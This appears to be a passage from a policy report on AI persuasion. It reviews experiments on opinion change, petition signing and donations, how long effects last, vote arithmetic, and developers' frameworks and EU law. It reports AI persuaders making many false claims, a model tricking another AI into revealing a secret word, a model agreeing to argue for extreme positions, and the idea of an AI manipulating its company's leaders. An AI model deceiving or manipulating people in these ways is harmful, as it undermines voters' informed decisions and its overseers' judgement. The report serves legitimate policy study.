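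An outsider could not copy this result with only a laptop. The small model can run on one, but the reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained through OpenAI's paid service. They also needed tens of thousands of conversations in which they had measured the change in opinion. The AI Security Institute does not allow the team to share most transcripts of such conversations from the 2026 contests, partly because people could use them to train persuasive models. Prompting a model to give facts is free and requires neither the reward model nor the transcripts.

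Other experiments show that a prompt's effect depends on the model. Chen and colleagues used the same prompt and found no overall benefit. It helped Claude, Gemini and Grok slightly, but it cut the number of people GPT-4.1 won over from 17.1 to 12.7 in every hundred. The models also differed in how persuasive they were. On immigration, Claude Sonnet 4 won over 22.4 people in every hundred and Grok 4 won over 18.8. Choosing the right model can therefore make persuasion somewhat more effective, but every model in the comparison was more persuasive than the campaign video.

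A stronger base model still matters. Among the open-weight models that the 2025 team trained the same way, larger ones were reliably more persuasive. The pattern was unclear among companies' own models, because each company trains its models differently. For a future model, the effect of scale will be hard to separate from that of better training, since developers usually change both at once. The 2026 contests ended in May, before Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra came out, so they cannot show whether persuasiveness has jumped again with the newest models.

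Personalisation had much less effect than many people feared. The researchers gave some models the participant's opinion and reasons, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. No method added more than one point. However, these methods used only a few facts that a stranger might know about someone, and a system that had talked to a person every day for a year would know much more.

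### More claims, less accuracy

In both large British projects, the number of factual claims appeared to be the main reason that AI changed opinions. In the 2025 study, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. In the 2026 study, slowing the AI down reduced the number of claims by about 25 and persuasion by 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points per claim. Each further claim probably adds less once a conversation already contains many, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

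In the 2025 study, the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The team fact-checked the models' claims mostly with AI, validated this method against professional fact-checkers, and rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when the prompt asked for facts, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. In Science News, Rand attributes the drop to a model eventually running out of good facts when it is told to produce a great many.

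Lying does not seem to make AI more persuasive. A large Llama model told to make up information made more false claims but did not persuade people more. However, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. In the 2026 contests, participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. A person deciding how to vote therefore gets little warning of false claims from the conversation itself.

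In all three countries where the election experiments were run, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told all of them to use facts.

The 2025 study estimates that combining the most effective model, prompt and training would produce a persuasion effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who started out disagreeing. Such an AI would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, and nearly 30 per cent of them would be wrong. The average condition in the study had an effect of 9.4 points and an error rate of 16 per cent. A determined persuader could therefore improve considerably on an ordinary chatbot, but the gain of 6.5 points is smaller than the effect the ordinary chatbot already has.

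### Getting people to act

Campaigns want votes and money, which they don't get just because people change their ratings on an opinion scale. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 14,779 British adults to take a political action. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website and sign a petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, giving their name and email address. Talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

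An approach's effect on attitudes was almost unrelated to its effect on signing, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. The information prompt was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst of eight strategies at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A combined strategy, in which the AI could also appeal to emotion, help people plan when to act or build up from small commitments, raised it by 23.7 points.

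The researchers explain this by saying that persuading and mobilising are different tasks. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI that is not a great debater could still help a campaign whose supporters tend not to vote. The contests with debaters are therefore a poor guide to which AI, or which prompt, would help win an election.

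In the last of the 2026 contests, canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers worked by text, though many of them would normally talk to people in person. People also give away a new bonus more easily than their wages, and sign a petition more easily than they change their vote.

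### How long the effect lasts

Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect in the US election experiment remained after a month. In the 2025 British study, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. These are large shares for a single conversation, and they make it unlikely that participants were just saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

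The longest follow-up comes from the 2026 contests. In September, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

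Most of the change in opinion therefore fades within a year if nobody renews it. This fading is less reassuring for elections than for slow changes in public opinion, because a campaign can time its conversations for the last week before the vote. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

### Persuasion outside a paid survey

Participants in the experiments were paid for their attention, whereas a voter can ignore a message from a chatbot. Most people would probably ignore an invitation to spend 14 minutes discussing tax policy. But participants in the 2025 study continued for seven turns on average, although they could have stopped after two without losing their fee, so it may be harder to get people to start a conversation than to keep them in it.

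A rough sum shows how much this matters:

votes changed = people contacted × share who take part × share of those who switch

Suppose a campaign messages a million voters, and one in a hundred agrees to a long conversation with its AI. If one in 25 of those switches, as in the US experiment, the campaign gains 400 votes. If all million instead see an advertisement that changes one vote in a thousand, the campaign gains 1,000, even though each conversation is 40 times as effective as each viewing. The AI would gain more votes only if more than 2.5 per cent of the people contacted took part. One vote in a thousand is an invented figure, but it is consistent with Vargiu and Nai's estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

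In the experiments, one persuader argued for one side, whereas a voter in a real campaign hears from several, who can answer each other. Much of the effect might cancel out if both parties used equally good AI, but not if only one party had access to the best models or if a developer's model argued better for one side.

Warning people beforehand may also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning, shown to randomly chosen participants before an AI tried to change their views, gave some protection. In earlier research, simply labelling a message as AI-generated did not have this effect. Knowing the AI's purpose does not make people immune either, since participants in the election experiments knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out.

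People already discuss politics with general-purpose chatbots, so the companies that run them do not have to find an audience. These conversations can persuade people without appearing to. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), 935 registered US voters discussed politics with models that had not been instructed to change anyone's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this experiment and a later one as evidence that such exchanges can shift people's political views. An effect of half a point, too small for a campaign to notice in one conversation, could matter if it pushed tens of millions of users the same way.

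There is much less evidence about deliberate use in the field. Political campaigns already send billions of text messages in each US election cycle, and earlier studies found that these texts measurably affect what voters do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. Their sources include a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election and Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models.

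Evidence that an operation used AI does not show that it changed minds. A campaign could measure the effect by having its AI contact a randomly chosen half of its list and comparing turnout or survey answers between the halves. People who run covert operations have no reason to publish such a comparison, and investigators who discover an operation usually see its messages without knowing what readers thought before. The number of accounts or messages is therefore a poor measure of an operation's influence.

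The experiments are even weaker evidence about fraud. Their participants gave small sums to a real charity, while a fraudster tries to take large sums from people who may be suspicious. An average effect could also be misleading, because a fraudster can profit from thousands of conversations even if only a handful succeed. AI's clearest advantage for fraud is that it can hold all those conversations without staff, which would be true even if it were no more persuasive than a person.

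Companion chatbots, which people talk to regularly for friendship or romance, might avoid several of the limits on other kinds of AI persuasion. Their users choose to talk to them, may trust them and come back often enough to renew any effect as it fades. Research on texting suggests that a relationship helps, since texts between friends can be unusually effective at getting people to vote. But nearly all the evidence on AI persuasion comes from one or a few short conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot, and a user who trusts a companion about loneliness may not want its opinion on immigration. A proper test would have to follow users for months and include a control group whose companions avoided politics.

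## Whether persuasion is a reason to restrict release

An AI system can hold millions of conversations at once, at any hour, so it could persuade many people even if most ignore what it tells them. If a 15-minute conversation costs $5 with a paid canvasser and 5 cents with an AI, talking to 200,000 voters costs $1 million with canvassers and $10,000 with AI. The strongest case for restricting release combines this low cost with the moderate persuasion effects found in experiments.

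### How modest persuasion could do serious harm

A political party could swing a close election with an AI system that persuades voters around the clock. A company could use one to sell gambling, useless medicines or expensive loans to the people least able to resist. A chatbot that is good at persuading people may also convince them to trust it on subjects where it is wrong. And if AI systems shape the public debate about how to govern AI, voters and legislators may notice a serious mistake too late to correct it, which would make the other harms harder to repair.

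Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, made an early version of the argument in *Persuasion Tools* (2020). It discusses software that tests messages on different audiences, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots, and coaches that tell a human persuader what to say. He thought these tools could improve faster than people's defences because they learn from a whole population at once, whereas earlier propagandists waited a long time for unreliable signs of success. He expected movements to use the tools on their own members as well as on outsiders. He thought this would leave fewer and stronger ideologies, whose followers would be harder to reason with and slower to cooperate against shared dangers, including AI.

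Kokotajlo expected gradual progress and a moderate decline in public reasoning, and gave a 5 per cent chance that the problem mattered more than making AI systems safe. He also doubted that anyone could do much to prevent it. His essay is therefore a better argument for preparing than for withholding a particular model. The experiments since then support his expectation of gradual progress, though personal data has helped AI persuaders less than he feared.

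In later versions of the argument, an AI needs to persuade only a few people. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes one that wins over the head of an AI company, who already expects AI to turn out well and is biased towards something they helped create. Mowshowitz suggests in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a highly persuasive AI might also convince other AI systems. Short conversations between strangers and chatbots are poor evidence about either possibility, because an executive may work with the same system every day for months. A deployment pause would not protect that executive, because the company's staff and leaders would still talk to the model, even though almost no one else would. If this danger is real, it is a stronger reason to pause development or strictly limit internal use than to pause deployment.

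### 4,000 votes, of which withholding prevents 800

The effect on elections is the easiest of these harms to estimate. In an invented example, 10 million people vote in a contest between two candidates, and one campaign's AI talks with 2 per cent of them, or 200,000 people. If one in 20 of those people switch to the campaign's candidate, and 40 per cent of those 10,000 switches last until election day, the candidate gains 4,000 votes. All the inputs are made up, but the switching rate lies between the one in 25 that researchers found in the United States and the one in ten they found in Canada and Poland.

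Withholding the newest model does not prevent all 4,000 switches, because the campaign can use an older one. If older models persuade four people in every hundred, the campaign still gains 3,200 votes. Withholding the new model prevents only the difference:

votes prevented = voters × share reached × (new model's switching rate − best alternative's rate) × share that lasts

This comes to 800 votes, which could occasionally decide an election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the US presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. But very few elections are that close. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so 800 switches change the lead by 1,600 votes, or 0.016 percentage points. If the lead is equally likely to fall anywhere from five points for one candidate to five points for the other, the chance that this changes the winner is 0.016 ÷ 10, or about one in 600.

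The table shows how the result depends on the inputs.

| Case | Share reached | People who switch per 100: new model / best alternative | Share that lasts | Votes gained with new model | Votes prevented by withholding it | Chance that withholding changes the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2% | 5 / 4 | 40% | 4,000 | 800 | 0.16% |
| Someone trains an older model to persuade | 2% | 5 / 4.8 | 40% | 4,000 | 160 | 0.03% |
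| Conversations take place in the last week | 2% | 5 / 4 | 90% | 9,000 | 1,800 | 0.36% |
| The persuader is a chatbot that many voters already use | 40% | 5 / 4 | 40% | 80,000 | 16,000 | 3.2% |
| The new model is far more persuasive | 2% | 15 / 4 | 40% | 12,000 | 8,800 | 1.8% |
| Far more persuasive, wider reach, last week | 20% | 15 / 4 | 90% | 270,000 | 198,000 | 40% |

The case for restricting release is strong when a new model is far more persuasive than any available model and can also reach a large share of voters. Low cost alone does not make the case strong, because older models are cheap too. The persuader that can reach 40 per cent of voters is probably the company that runs a popular chatbot. Withholding the newest model would not stop that company from making its existing chatbot favour one side, so outsiders would also need to test the chatbot's political behaviour.

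These sums assume that only one campaign uses AI. If both do, limited release could be worse than either general release or a complete hold. A campaign that got the new model through a trusted partner would have an 800-vote advantage over an opponent with only older models. Under the other two policies, neither campaign would have that advantage.

### How much more persuasive the newest model is

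Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) directly compares the persuasiveness of two successive models. Researchers recruited 610 people in Britain. Some talked to a chatbot that had been told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative methods it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments on the same subject. The researchers compared the two groups' changes of opinion and their willingness to donate to a related cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro outperformed the flashcards on most measures, but the difference between it and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant.

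On this evidence, withholding Gemini 3 Pro would have prevented little manipulation while its predecessor stayed on sale. But a study of this size could easily miss a small improvement. A rough rule for the number of people needed to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference is:

people per model = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The standard deviation measures how much the results vary from person to person. If it is 20 points, detecting a one-point difference takes about 6,400 people per model, while detecting an 11-point difference takes about 53. Google's test was therefore too small to rule out the advantage in the original example, but it was probably large enough to detect an increase that would make withholding a model worthwhile.

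A newer or more capable model is not always more persuasive. Before OpenAI released deep research, a system that searches the web and writes long reports, it tested whether the model could trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word. Deep research won 24 per cent of the games, while the smaller o3-mini won 62 per cent. The target was another AI, so the test reveals little about persuading people. OpenAI's *Deep research system card* also says that anyone planning mass persuasion would probably prefer a cheaper, faster and less wordy model. A rule that restricts only the most capable models could therefore miss the ones that propagandists would choose.

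### Open weights, insiders, false beliefs and free speech

Critics of restriction point out that outsiders can make existing open-weight models more persuasive, as researchers did with a small one in the British experiments. In the table's second row, such an improvement reduces the benefit of withholding from 800 votes to 160. Supporters can reply that the method depended on a large experimental dataset and on OpenAI's training service. Researchers can keep such data private, and companies can refuse to train models for persuasion, without delaying any release.

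A deployment pause also leaves the most persuasive model with a company that has products to sell and laws to lobby for or against. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, overlooks this problem. It requires safeguards against misuse, including manipulation, only before external deployment, and it treats background checks and access restrictions as enough to deal with insiders. Those measures may stop a rogue employee, but they would not stop the company's leaders from using the model for lobbying or marketing. A development pause prevents the problem for any model it stops from being developed. For an existing model, the company could promise not to use it for political or commercial persuasion before release, and embedded evaluators could check that it keeps the promise.

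Persuasion can also do good. Chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories, and a health service could use one to help smokers quit. But older models can also do this, so withholding one new model sacrifices little of this benefit, just as it prevents little harm. The truth may not win even if everyone has a good persuader. Kokotajlo thought that it could but probably wouldn't, and in the British experiments false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. The results will depend heavily on what the people who run these systems tell them to argue.

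The objection about speech is harder to answer. Candidates, charities and newspapers try to change people's minds, which is lawful and necessary in a democracy. A campaign that can't afford canvassers might use AI to answer one that can. If a government could block a model for being too persuasive, it could be tempted to block one whose arguments it disliked. The blocking power Amodei proposed to Congress covers four risks, which do not include persuasion.

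Supporters of restricting release can reply that delaying a product does not silence anyone, since people can still make the same arguments themselves. They can add that rules against fraud, hidden sponsorship and fake identities apply to every opinion equally. This reply works well for rules about how people use AI, but it is much less convincing for a deployment pause, which would stop programmers and accountants from using a model because another customer might use it for politics.

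### Why OpenAI dropped its persuasion limit and Google added one

OpenAI once had almost exactly the policy that the argument for restriction supports. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks, listed persuasion as one of four risks to be rated from "low" to "critical". According to OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025), the company could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place.

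In February 2025 OpenAI rated its deep research model as a medium risk for persuasion. In one test, human judges compared the model's arguments with successful replies from a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their views. The model's arguments had roughly an 80 to 90 per cent chance of beating a randomly chosen human one. OpenAI said the model's slowness and cost made it poorly suited to mass campaigns. The company was already reconsidering its approach, because the influence operations it had detected often relied on repeated contact or emotional dependence, which its tests did not measure.

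Two months later, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for a risk that the company will track:

- there is a plausible way for it to cause severe harm;
- tests can measure the capability behind it;
- the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage;
- nobody could already cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with older tools;
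- the harm is immediate or impossible to repair.

OpenAI does not explain which conditions persuasion fails. Persuasion is clearly measurable, and cheap AI might make campaigns possible that nobody could afford before. It probably fails the conditions on severity and speed. Changing an election result does not directly kill anyone, and people can change their minds again, although they may have to live with the winner for years. A war caused by mass persuasion would be severe enough, but the chain of causes would be long and uncertain.

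OpenAI argued that many of the problems need solutions across society. It would rely on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, quoted by Fortune (2025), suggested that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI was worrying only about ordinary, reversible persuasion, and that the danger would not remain ordinary or reversible.

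OpenAI's decision not to track persuasion is reasonable as long as each new model is only slightly more persuasive than the last. But although the company still studies persuasion, it promises to measure only tracked capabilities for every major deployment, so a sudden jump in persuasiveness could go unnoticed until after release. OpenAI could test every model for persuasion without promising to withhold any of them. This would take little extra effort and would let the company detect a jump before release.

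Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, announced a threshold for "harmful manipulation" in September 2025. A model crosses it if someone could use the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and may change it. When asked how the company was limiting the danger, a representative pointed to monitoring and new tests, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) measures both how well a model manipulates people and how often it tries.

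If a model crosses the threshold, Google must judge that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level before it releases the model publicly. It may consider whether comparable models with weaker safeguards are already public. This comparison, the same as in the voting example, is sensible for a single decision. But if every developer makes it, each can justify a release by pointing to the others, and the models on sale can become steadily more manipulative even though no single release seems to matter. Comparing new models with a fixed baseline, such as the best model from two years earlier, would reveal the gradual change.

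Other developers also test for this risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation as a dangerous capability, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of frontier risk.

A model that can persuade may still refuse to do so. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to argue for harmful positions. The newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly any request for persuasion. Google had found that the same model was below its threshold for dangerous manipulation. Training a model to refuse such requests is much cheaper than withholding it, but a user refused by one company's model can try another's.

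### Laws on manipulation, disclosure and political use

The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices, whatever the size or age of the model behind them. Article 5 forbids companies to sell or use an AI system that works through subliminal, purposely manipulative or deceptive techniques. This ban applies only if the system seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also forbids systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in harmful ways. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

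A chatbot could well break this law by pressing ruinous loans on people already in debt, but probably not by openly arguing for a tax cut, even if it changed many votes. It would also be hard to prove that someone suffered significant harm by voting for a different candidate. The Act also classes systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk. Once that part of the law takes effect, their providers will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight.

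Disclosure rules do not require anyone to judge an argument. The AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. OpenAI has supported state bills in Florida and California on marking the origin of AI-generated content. In experiments, telling people that a message came from AI has not made it less persuasive, so disclosure is unlikely to reduce the 4,000 votes much. It is mainly useful because journalists, opponents and regulators can see who is running a campaign and respond to it.

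Restrictions on political use address elections more directly than restrictions on release. A developer can close the accounts of campaigns that break its rules, such as OpenAI's ban on campaigning and lobbying. Deciding what counts as campaigning is difficult, since a campaign worker's request for a leaflet may look the same as a student's. A law could instead limit what registered parties and paid consultants do, for example by forbidding them to contact voters with chatbots that pose as people.

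| Measure | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment pause on the newest model | Outsiders' use of its extra persuasive power | Persuasion with older or open-weight models; the developer's own use |
| A threshold like Google's | A large jump found in tests before release | Many small improvements; cheap mass use of weaker models |
| Refusals and account bans | Open requests for propaganda on a company's own service | Disguised requests; models running on private computers |
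| The EU's ban on manipulative techniques | Deceptive or exploitative systems that cause significant harm | Most open political argument; operators whom regulators can't find |
| Disclosure duties | Hidden machines and sponsors, if the operator obeys the law or investigators find it | The effect on people who know they are talking to AI |
| Limits on political use | Campaigns and consultants with something to lose | Harmful sales; covert foreign operations; undue trust in chatbots |

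All of these measures except the deployment pause leave ordinary customers with most of the model's benefits, and several also apply to models already on sale. None of the measures, including the pause, is strong against covert operators with open-weight models. A temporary hold would make the most sense if a test found a large jump in persuasiveness, because the developer could use the time to train refusals, warn election officials and repeat the test with more people.

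GPT-2 is the closest well-documented case of a developer holding back a model over persuasion, though OpenAI worried more about the quantity of believable text than about a model that could win arguments. The developers that held back models in 2026 gave other reasons. Deep research's medium rating allowed OpenAI to release it under the old rule, and Google judged Gemini 3 Pro acceptable to deploy after its manipulation results were far below the level that would have triggered a closer review. Companies do not always publish every reason for a delay, so persuasion may have played an undisclosed part in some decisions.
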